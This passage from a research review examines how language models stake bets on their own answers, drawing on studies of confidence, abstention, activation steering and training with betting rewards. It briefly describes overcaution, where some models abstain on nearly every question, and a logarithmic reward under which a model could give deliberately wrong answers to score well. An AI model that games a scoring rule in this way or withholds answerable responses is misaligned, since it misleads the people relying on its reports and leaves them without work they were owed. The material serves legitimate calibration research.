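All six of Chandramouli and Gernand's models took more risks under loss wording, which is the strongest evidence that models learned human patterns. Random sensitivity to wording would not shift every model in the same direction. The reversals in Payne's scenarios don't rule out learning from people, since human framing effects also vary with the subject and the exact words.

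However, models that simply copied human choices should have a λ of about 2 in simple gambles. Marks and Vollberg found values near 1, and their models' ratings favoured gains. The researchers suggest that the ratings may reflect the models' training text, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. If so, people's writing can teach a model something different from how people choose. An earlier version of the experiment fits this explanation, because it found the same bias in a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

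Small edits can reverse a framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Loss wording raised the probability that the model assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original version but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. Recording only the model's choices would have missed most of the effect in the original version, where Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 responses to gain wording and in 485 of 500 responses to loss wording.

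*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also questions whether prospect theory describes models well. It found behaviour consistent with the theory only in sufficiently large models. When prompts expressed uncertainty in words instead of numbers, the estimated parameters became unstable. Models ranked these expressions in the same order but assigned them widely different probabilities.

The two views are partly compatible. A model may learn from text that a losing team should take risks and a worried employee should avoid them. Its choices would then follow what people write about each setting, without reflecting a stable dislike of losses. This explains the results better than a single λ for all settings, so experimenters have little reason to correct a model's wagers with a λ estimated from unrelated gambles.

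Giving Payne's career scenario to people could help test this explanation, since the study had no human participants. If people also play safer under its loss wording, the models' reversal would be evidence that they learned a human pattern. If people take more risks, as prospect theory predicts, the models would more likely be reacting to the words in a way that people don't.

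## Why might a model's stake depart from its confidence?

Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of being right and can stake any number from 0 to 1 under the quadratic rule. The best stake is 0.8, but the model stakes 0.5. Loss aversion would explain this only if λ were 4, and most models have a λ near 1 in simple gambles. A wager can go wrong at any of five steps, and each kind of error would produce a different pattern in the data.

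| Step | What happens | What an error would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Internal signal | The model's internal activity differs between answers that are likely to be right and likely to be wrong | No measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well |
| Readout | The signal becomes an estimate that the model can use | Token probabilities separate right from wrong better than stated confidence and stakes do |
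| Payoff calculation | The model combines the estimate with the possible gain and loss | Stated confidence is accurate, but stakes don't follow the payoffs unless the prompt supplies the calculation |
| Choice of stake | The model settles on an amount | The model works out the best stake correctly and then picks another |
| Written response | The model writes the amount | Stakes pile up on a few round numbers, or change when the model must write letters instead of digits |

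Errors in the confidence signal or its readout lower metacognitive sensitivity, and correcting for loss aversion (λ) cannot restore it. A consistent error in choosing the stake mostly shifts the wagering criterion. Signal, readout and choice of stake are categories for sorting errors, and a model need not go through them one by one.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error late in such a sequence. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find its way through a small maze described in text. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. The researchers asked for the reports separately, so the model may not have used that information when it chose its move.

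Three 2026 studies led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind examine the steps between a model's internal signal and its behaviour. They measure abstention instead of stakes, so they provide only indirect evidence about wagers.

### Is there a signal to read?

When a model chooses between two answers, it gives each one a score and computes the token probabilities from these scores. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap between the two scores behaves like the strength of the evidence for an answer. In one task, models saw two patches of visual noise and said which had the higher contrast. The researchers made many pairs with the same difference in contrast but different random detail.

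If the gap reflects evidence, a larger gap should mean a better chance of being right, even among equally difficult pairs. As the pairs get easier, the gap should also grow for correct answers and shrink for wrong ones. It should usually be small when a model gets an easy pair wrong, because the random detail rarely outweighs a large difference in contrast by much.

Both predictions held in almost every test, across three models that answered directly and one that reasoned first. They also held when Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, judged which of two cities had more people, although it was right only 62% of the time. With blurred pictures of more complex scenes, answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be right, but the gap no longer shrank for wrong answers. The researchers don't know what counts as evidence in that task, so they can't tell whether the signal or their theory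 of it failed.

Kumaran and colleagues then showed Qwen its own answers to the contrast task and told it to withhold any answer it thought had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them. Of the answers it gave, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. They call this policy near-optimal because a simple cutoff on the score gap would have withheld almost the same answers.

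Qwen's policy was far from optimal by the standard in the prompt. Of the answers it withheld, 91.2% were right, so a well-calibrated model would have given most of them. If giving an answer counts as a high stake, the hit rate was 13% and the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. That makes d′ about 2, which is high, and the criterion c about 2.1, which is extremely strict. The signal and its readout worked well, but the cutoff was too strict. The cutoff also depended strongly on the prompt's wording, since looser prompts made Qwen give nearly every answer and stricter ones made it withhold nearly all of them.

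### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models use a confidence signal to decide when to answer. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each:

1. Each model answered every question. The researchers recorded its token-probability confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and separately asked how confident it was in its answer.
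2. They added an option to abstain and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry.
3. They altered one model's internal activity while it decided.
4. They told each model to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its token-probability confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or topic of the question. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. That threshold would imply a λ of 3.3 for an even bet. But GPT-4o was told to be cautious and was told, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, so it may only have been following instructions.

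The third phase used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The researchers compared its internal activity when it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity when the preference was weak. Using a technique called activation steering, they then added or subtracted this difference while the model handled 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

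Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The split is less informative than it looks because they measured the change in confidence partly by how much probability moved from the abstention option to the answers, and the model abstains when that option has the highest probability. They also built the steering from the same comparison. The experiment shows that the steering direction controls abstention, but not that it represents the chance of being right.

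The accuracy figures give some reason for doubt. Steering from low to high confidence raised the share of questions answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the model kept its earlier answers, the additional ones were right about 51% of the time, so the answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were only slightly worse than those it gave.

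In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose one that worked.

### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. Yet it was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers. Kumaran (2026) followed up on this mismatch in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

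In this experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told it could later abstain. Kumaran then showed it the answer and asked whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". This is closer to a post-decision wager than most abstention tests because the answer is already fixed.

Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. In four models that didn't reason first, token probabilities scored 62% to 80% and confidence ratings in words scored 53% to 65%. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, these ranges correspond to a d′ of 0.4 to 1.2 for token probabilities and 0.1 to 0.5 for the ratings.

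The same measure can show how well confidence predicts whether a model will commit to its answer. Across these four models and four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 16 percentage points. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

A model's confidence estimate can predict abstention better than correctness even if it is an honest attempt to judge correctness, because the model may abstain whenever the estimate is low. To test whether this explains the gap, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment (median score 64%) but not correctness (49%). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit.

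This test can't fully rule out the innocent explanation, because an honest estimate can be noisy. If the model abstains when its noisy estimate is low, the noise will affect both its rating and its decision. The remainder would then predict commitment but not correctness, as Kumaran found. On either explanation, stated confidence and commitment share a component unrelated to whether the answer is right.

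Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity, recorded just after the model had answered and before any mention of abstaining. The classifier scored 94% at predicting whether the model would later abstain and 66% at predicting whether its answer was correct. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because the decision depends on the model's own processing while correctness depends on facts that the model may not have.

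To test cause and effect, Kumaran took the internal direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token-probability confidence. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The intervention changed the internal state behind the rating rather than the rating itself, so it doesn't show that writing a higher number would make a model commit to an answer.

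Stated confidence may differ from token probabilities because it forms later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), altering a model's internal activity at the point where it produced its answer didn't change its stated confidence, which depended instead on a state that appeared after the answer. Still, stated confidence outperformed token probabilities in four of seven comparisons with Kumaran's reasoning models, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which one performs better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers.

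### A stake that agrees with stated confidence

A model also sets its stake after answering, so the stake may depend on the same internal state as its stated confidence. The two would then agree even if neither predicted correctness well.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. It says it is very confident in 50 answers, of which 32 are right, and it stakes high on exactly those 50, so its stakes match its stated confidence perfectly. But 64% of its high-stake answers are right, compared with 56% of the others, so the stakes only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones (d′ is 0.2). An experimenter who used stated confidence to validate the stakes would be comparing two measures of the model's readiness to commit.

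None of the models in Kumaran's study placed a bet, so this remains a hypothesis. One result from Pawitan and Holmes doesn't fit it well, because GPT-4o kept nearly all the answers on which it had offered even odds. But someone who thinks two answers are equally likely has no reason to switch, so keeping an answer may be a weaker sign of commitment than giving it to a user.

### Preference, imitation, habit or miscalculation

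Even a model with a good estimate of its chances can stake too much or too little. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* includes an example in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and the model's confidence was 95%. Answering would earn 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average, but the model concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. A model with a λ above about 2.4 would reach that conclusion. A model might also reach it by imitating the way people write about large penalties, or because it never calculated the average.

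If the cause is a preference over outcomes, one λ should account for the model's stakes under different payoffs, even when the prompt lists the expected score of every stake. A model with λ = 2 should require 67% confidence for an even bet and 86% for a bet that loses three times what it can win. A single λ poorly describes GPT-4o's response to stated thresholds, even if the rescaled token probabilities used to measure its confidence may not match the estimate it used. According to the rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its decisions, GPT-4o needed about 65% confidence at a threshold of 20%, 82% at 50% and 99% at 80%, which would require λ values of 7.5, 4.6 and 18.5.

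If a model imitates human betting language, its stakes would depend on the setting. It might bet boldly in a prompt about a poker night and cautiously in one about a pension, even if both prompts had the same answer, unit and payoffs and stated every expected score. The shift should also match the way people write about each setting. Nobody has run this test on post-decision wagers. The nearest evidence is in *Nudgeability*, where Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning just before it chose whether to answer a question itself or use a tool. The sentence said either that the model felt confident in its answer or that it did not.

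Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models used the tool more often after an inserted sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But when the sentence changed a model's choice, the new choice suited the model's ability on that question only 42% of the time, 2 points better than random changes. So one sentence can change a decision without making it better informed. This doesn't show that models copy gamblers, though, because the sentence was about confidence and a model could reasonably treat it as information.

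If a model has acquired a habit of answering in training, its choices should depend on whether the cautious option withholds the answer. An experimenter could test this by offering a model a choice between answering for points and abstaining for zero points, then replacing abstention with giving the answer and staking zero. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but a model with this habit would rarely abstain and would be willing to stake zero. The other three explanations give no reason to expect this difference. The habit could explain why models almost never abstain in RiskEval. Kumaran suggests that training may also reward a confident or cautious style regardless of whether the answers are correct, although the experiments don't identify the cause.

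If a model fails to compute expected value, its stakes should improve when someone else does the arithmetic. Its errors should also be larger when a bet wins 7 points and loses 13 than when it wins and loses 10. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* has the most direct evidence. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. Models refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. When offered a plain gamble with the same payoffs and no question, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

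Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence estimate and the decision also helped. With an 8-point penalty, this raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05, while listing the same steps in a single prompt left it at −3.29. The separate prompts also improved the models' answers and, on most of the question sets, their confidence estimates, so better arithmetic can't explain the whole gain. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

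For the models tested so far, the evidence favors miscalculation over a stable dislike of losses as the reason stakes depart from confidence. A model that doesn't calculate the expected score has to base its stake on something else, and an obvious candidate is the way people talk about risk. In abstention tests, models are plausibly bold because they are in the habit of answering. More than one of these causes can be present at once.

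### Can a stake mean anything if points have no value?

A model's stakes can be informative even though losing 10 points in a prompt leaves it no worse off. They are informative if the model stakes more on its correct answers than on its errors, just as a thermometer is informative if its readings match the temperature. The bets on other models' answers in Todasco's experiment were informative in this way, although the currency was worthless.

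The objection undermines the usual way to convert a stake into a probability, which assumes that the bettor tries to raise its expected score. An experimenter can prompt a model to do so but can't assume that it will, and still has to check its stakes against its accuracy.

The objection also limits what we can infer from λ. If a model chooses as if losses counted twice as much as gains, λ = 2 is a useful summary of its choices, but it isn't evidence that the model minds losing.

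An experimenter can check whether the points have any effect by asking for a stake on an answer in one conversation and a confidence rating for the same answer in another, both from 0 to 100. If the two numbers always match and don't change with the payoffs, the stake is just a confidence rating, though it may still be a good one. If the stakes move in the direction the payoffs require, the model is using the points in its decision, whether or not they have any value to it.

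## Can training with betting rewards bring stakes and confidence together?

A prompt can describe a payoff in points, but the points have no consequences once the conversation ends. Developers can give them consequences through reinforcement learning. A model answers many questions, a program scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward then affects the model's behavior in later conversations, even if no prompt mentions it.

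### Confidence as a bet

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained models to treat a confidence rating as a bet. They prompted the models only for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. The bet is in the reward, which gives a high rating more points than a low one if the answer is right and fewer if it is wrong.

If the model reports a probability q, it scores ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If its real chance of being right is p, its expected score is

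p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The derivative of this score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when it is above. The score is therefore highest at q = p, so this is a proper scoring rule. For p = 0.8, an honest report scores −0.50 on average, a report of 90% scores −0.54, and a report of 99% scores −0.93.

Each step up the scale works like a separate bet. Moving from 5 to 6 pays off if the model is more than 55% sure, and moving from 8 to 9 if it is more than 85% sure. The last step, from 9 to 10, requires 98%. (The researchers count a 10 as 99.9%, because a wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity.)

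The logarithmic reward can also favor deliberately wrong answers, as in Pęski and Stewart's example. If a model is 40% sure of its best answer, giving that answer and reporting its confidence honestly has an expected reward of −0.67, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores close to the maximum of zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence rating. This order also makes their method resemble a post-decision wager.

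They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They then tested it on medical questions (MedQA) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) without further training. As in Kumaran's study, separation in the table is how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and 50% is chance.

| Questions | Calibration error before | After | Separation before | After |
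|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 59% | 86% |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 51% | 66% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 54% | 64% |

On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy stayed at 63%, while its metacognitive sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.5. These d′ values assume that confidence follows two normal curves of equal width. The improvement was smaller on new questions. On CommonsenseQA, the model became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration did not improve.

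The researchers also trained a separate classifier to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. It did nearly as well as the model's trained ratings on TriviaQA, with a separation of 82%, but its separation was only 54% and 55% on the two new sets, where the trained ratings did better. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved on TriviaQA, though their calibration errors after training ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

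These results are good evidence that a betting reward can improve verbal confidence. They don't show whether the trained models would also stake points sensibly, because the researchers never asked them to bet under a stated payoff.

### Training the size of the stake

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) trained stakes directly in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. Several language models predict the answer to the same question, and a small extra network attached to each model sets a stake based on the model's internal activity. Predictions with larger stakes then get more weight in a combined forecast.

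In a standard wagering scheme, a model's payout is its stake multiplied by the difference between its score and the stake-weighted average score. A model that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, and one that expects to fall short should stake nothing. A linear bet of 1 to 10 points rewards the same all-or-nothing strategy.

Luo and colleagues compare each model with a baseline that depends only on the others, and subtract a cost that grows with the square of the stake. If A is the expected advantage over the baseline and w the stake, the expected payout is

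wA − cw²,

where c sets the size of the cost. For a positive A, the best stake is A/(2c), so doubling the advantage doubles the stake. The researchers report that the combined forecasts matched those of methods that learn the weights centrally.

A model that is 95% sure of its answer to an easy question should stake almost nothing if the other models are equally sure, so these stakes are not probabilities of being correct. Because the added network produces the stake, the experiment doesn't show that a language model can learn to write a suitable stake itself.

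### Making decisions agree with stated probabilities

Another approach is to teach a model to act on the probability it states. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this for bets on outside events, such as whether a student would drop out or a machine would fail. As in post-decision wagering, the model must turn a probability into a bet, though here the bet is not on its own decision.

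The researchers first asked each model for the probability of an event five times and averaged the replies. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with a payoff and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five payoffs, with break-even probabilities from 9% to 91%, and described each in eight ways. Three of these are:

- a bookmaker's bet that costs 100 if the event doesn't happen and wins 500 if it does
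- a trading contract with a price of 100 and a profit of 500 if the event happens
- a choice between a flat fee of 100 and a contingency payment of 600 if the event happens

All three descriptions break even at a probability of 17%. A loss-averse bettor with λ = 2.25 would need 31% to accept the bookmaker's bet, but still only 17% to choose the contingency payment if she counted both payments as gains. The overall error rates combine the descriptions, so they don't show whether the models made this distinction.

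The models learned to reproduce written examples, without a betting reward. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the decision that had the higher expected value. Some also included the reasoning and calculation.

Before training, six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families contradicted their stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions when they answered without reasoning. Mentioning payoffs also shifted their stated probabilities by much more than random variation would. Training on the short examples reduced both problems in every model.

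The decision rule transferred well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The rule transferred less well to new descriptions. When the researchers left a whole class of descriptions out of training, such as both the bookmaker's bet and the trading contract, models trained on short examples still made the wrong decision 16% to 43% of the time. They did better when training included a related description.

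Training with calculations reduced errors to below 2% on familiar descriptions for three of the larger models. But on entirely new classes of description, three models did worse after training than they had before it, when Yamin and colleagues asked them to reason step by step. The models had partly learned how to handle particular kinds of payoff, so doing well on familiar bets doesn't guarantee doing well on a new one.

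### How penalties change abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues found that penalties in prompts hardly affected frontier models, so they put the penalties into training. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost L points, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score at a confidence of L/(1 + L). They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of L.

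The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the average score if a wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

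Each of the two models trained with a penalty scored best under its own penalty. The 10-point model's abstention rate was 28 percentage points higher than the 1-point model's. If the models otherwise behaved alike, their results imply that about 88% of those extra withheld answers would have been right. Under a 10-point penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%, so the 10-point model's caution was close to optimal for its reward.

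Training can also produce too much caution. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a 20-point penalty for errors ended up abstaining on every question and earning nothing. Yet the model trained with a 10-point penalty would have earned an average of 0.56 points even under the 20-point penalty. The 20-point model probably got stuck. The algorithm learns by comparing several responses to the same question, so if they all abstain, it has no difference to learn from. The 10-point model also abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

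### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if users have different needs. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model with penalties from 0 to 10 and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, so stating the penalty in the prompt had helped little.

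*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, reports an even weaker result. The researchers put a confidence threshold between 0 and 100% in each training prompt and set the penalty to match. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning one strategy from so many changing thresholds.

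*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. At a 50% threshold, right responses earn +1 and wrong ones −1, each 1 point from the average. At a 90% threshold, they earn +1 and −9, each 5 points from the average. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second, turns both pairs into +1 and −1, which removes the difference between the penalties.

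The researchers removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, so that a few huge penalties wouldn't dominate training. A single 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a 10% threshold and 49% at a 90% threshold. When they restored the division, the model stopped distinguishing between thresholds, which supports their explanation.

The division can't explain every failure, though, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm without it and their single model still responded weakly.

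The new model responded to the threshold and had learned to be more cautious, but it still badly overestimated some of its answers. At the 90% threshold, only about 81% of the answers it gave were correct, on average, across eight sets of questions. On one set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model reported a probability and a separate rule compared it with the threshold. They derived the reward for the reported probability by averaging the payoffs over all thresholds, which gives exactly the quadratic wager described earlier. The model can therefore learn to report one honest probability that works at every threshold, instead of learning a different policy for each.

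### Caution that looks like loss aversion

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. Answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the model is 75% sure. At 70%, it would score 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average by answering, so it learns to abstain.

An experimenter who doesn't know about this training then offers the model an even bet, which wins or loses 1 point. At 70% confidence, the bet is worth 0.4 points on average, but the model may keep its trained habit and refuse. If it accepts only above 75%, the experimenter will calculate a λ of 3. But the model learned a rule that maximised its training reward and applied it to a different payoff, without ever giving a lost point more weight than a gained one.

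The 10-point model in Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiment shows how large this effect could be. It withheld answers that were about 88% likely to be right. Someone who assumed the bets were even would infer a λ of about 7.

Conversely, a model that learned to always answer in standard training, and still does so in a test with penalties, will seem to have a λ close to zero.

An experimenter can distinguish a trained habit from loss aversion by changing the payoff. The table gives the confidence at which each kind of bettor would accept the bet.

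| Bet | No loss aversion | λ = 3 | Fixed habit of requiring 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1, lose 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Win 1, lose 3 | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Win 1, lose 9 | 90% | 96% | 75% |

Training with betting rewards can bias a model's stakes in the same way as loss aversion. If a developer used the quadratic wager as a reward but multiplied the penalty for errors by 2.25, a model with an 80% chance of being right would earn the most reward by staking 0.64. A bettor who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25) would choose the same stake.

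### Coherent bets on wrong probabilities

A model's bets can match its stated confidence perfectly and still lose points. Suppose its stated confidence is 90% for every answer, but only half of its answers are right. It accepts every bet that wins 1 point or loses 3, because at 90% accuracy it would gain an average of 0.6 points per bet. At its actual accuracy, it loses an average of 1 point per bet. If it refused half of these bets at random, its betting would match its stated confidence less closely, but it would lose only half as many points on average.

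Coherence training doesn't fix this problem. Yamin and colleagues deliberately trained each model toward its own probabilities instead of the real outcomes, and they point out that they measured coherence rather than accuracy. If a model starts out overconfident, such training can make it act on that overconfidence more consistently.

Rewarding Doubt addresses the other half of the problem by making the reward depend on whether the answer is right. Developers could first train a model to report accurate probabilities and then teach it to base its bets on them, but none of these studies tested that combination.

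Training for coherence also makes agreement between stakes and stated confidence less useful as evidence. In a model without this training, a low stake beside a rating of 95% might alert a researcher to a doubtful answer. After training, the model may produce a stake that fits the rating even when the answer is doubtful, so the researcher would miss that warning.

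## How should a wagering test for a language model be designed?

An experimenter can separate doubt from loss aversion by adapting Fleming and Dolan's design and having a language model bet on the same saved answers under every payoff.

### Record the answer first

The model answers each question in a conversation that doesn't mention points or bets. The experimenter saves the answer, grades it against the known solution and records the model's token-probability confidence. Each later request for a stake or a confidence rating starts a new conversation that shows the question and the saved answer. Kumaran and colleagues used this kind of prompt to measure verbal confidence, showing the model its previous answer and offering ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with its own range of probabilities.

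Mentioning the stakes before the model answers can change how well it does the task. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked three models to sort sentences into two categories and warned them that one of the answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 sensibly required more evidence before giving the risky answer. But in one task, detecting whether someone had deleted the word "the", its ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart also differed by 41% between one of the warnings and no warning.

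Answers that change between prompts can distort a comparison even if accuracy stays the same. Moon compared the answers that models withheld with those that would have been withheld using another signal, P(True), which is the probability that a model gives to "correct" when a new prompt asks whether a particular answer is right. Of every 100 answers withheld, about 7 more were correct when the models chose which to withhold than when P(True) was used to choose. But some answers differed between prompts, and two other ways of handling them gave figures of about 1 and 15.

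The experimenter also has to define token-probability confidence in advance. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.3, the other options 0.1 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.6. Its confidence in B is 30% if all tokens count, but 75% if only the valid options count. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that switching between these two definitions changed the calibration error of small open models by an average of 15 percentage points. The second definition suits multiple-choice questions better. For free-form answers, P(True) avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

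### Vary the stake, the ratio and the wording

The model then chooses between a low and a high stake on each saved answer. The figures below are the amounts the high stake adds to the possible gain and loss.

| Feature | Example settings | Bets of a model with a fixed λ |
|---|---|---|
| Stake size | Win or lose 4, 40 or 400 points | Stay the same |
| Gain-to-loss ratio | Win 4 points, or lose 2, 3, 4 or 8 | Become more cautious as the loss grows |
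| Wording | Points, pounds, or a score that rises and falls | Stay the same |

Testing every combination of settings takes 36 prompts for each answer. This would show, for example, whether larger stakes make a model more cautious only when the stakes are in pounds. An experimenter who changed the currency and the stake together couldn't tell which one affected the bets. The questions should also range from easy to hard, as the strings did in the word experiment, because a model that is 99% sure of everything has little reason to change its bets.

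In separate conversations, the model rates its confidence with no points at stake, using the same layout and range of responses as in the wagering test. A second version of this rating includes the description of the payoff but still asks only for confidence. If ratings in the second version fall as the possible loss grows, the payoff may be changing the model's reported confidence, not just its willingness to bet.

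### Bets with known odds

A model could stake little on an answer because it doubts the answer or because it is averse to the bet. To test for the second cause, the experimenter can state the odds by offering the same payoff for drawing a red ball from an urn of 75 red balls and 25 blue ones. If the model doesn't stake high on red, the payoff or a general tendency to stake low is enough to explain its low stakes on answers in which it has 75% confidence. If it stakes high on red but low on those answers, the difference must be related to how it judges or bets on its own answers.

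The experimenter can estimate λ by varying the number of red balls. Suppose the model accepts an even bet with 70 red balls out of 100 but refuses it with 69. Its λ is then between 69/31 and 70/30, or about 2.2 to 2.3. The experimenter can use this λ to predict the model's bets on the saved answers and compare the predictions with its actual bets.

The urn bets should use the same amounts and wording as the bets on answers. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) varied the range of gains and losses they showed people and found loss aversion, no loss aversion or its reverse, depending on the range. If a model responds similarly, a λ estimated from urn bets with gains up to 40 points and losses up to 20 might not apply to bets on answers where both go up to 40.

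Having the model bet on a draw from an urn is a cleaner test than telling it that its answer has a 75% chance of being right, because with an urn the model has no answer to reassess. When Moon told models the probability that their answers were right, two of the four families of small models gave their own assessment about as much weight as the stated probability.

### Wording, option order and repeated samples

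If a test uses only one prompt, an effect of its wording can look like loss aversion. At a threshold of 75%, models abstained on 35% of questions with one paraphrase of Moon's scoring rule and 10% with another, a much larger difference than raising the threshold made. The test therefore needs several paraphrases of each payoff, and an effect of the payoff should appear in all or most of them.

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. This could be due to risk aversion or to a reaction to the word "bet", so the test should also include a version that avoids betting language.

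If option A is always the high stake, a model that prefers the letter A will appear to prefer high stakes. The experimenter should ask again with the options reversed and average the two results, as Moon did for P(True).

Sampling repeatedly from the same prompt shows how much a model's stakes vary. If the model reasons before choosing a stake, each repetition needs new reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, which resampling only the final number would have missed.

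The last check is whether the model understands the payoff. The experimenter can ask how many points a wrong answer at the high stake would lose, and which stake has the higher expected score at 60% and 80% confidence. These questions belong in a separate conversation because they could prompt a calculation that the model wouldn't otherwise make when it bets. If the model answers them incorrectly, the experimenter has little reason to interpret its stakes as loss aversion. Even if it answers correctly, it may not do the calculation when it bets.

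### The same confidence with a higher λ

Suppose a model has 800 saved answers, 200 each at confidence levels of 55%, 65%, 75% and 95%. It is perfectly calibrated, so 580 are right and 220 are wrong. The experimenter offers an even bet on each answer, first in points and then in pounds, and the switch to pounds raises the model's λ from 2.25 to 3.5.

| | λ = 2.25 | λ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even confidence | 69% | 78% |
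| Confidence levels with high stakes | 75% and 95% | 95% |
| High stakes on correct answers | 340 of 580 (59%) | 190 of 580 (33%) |
| High stakes on errors | 60 of 220 (27%) | 10 of 220 (5%) |
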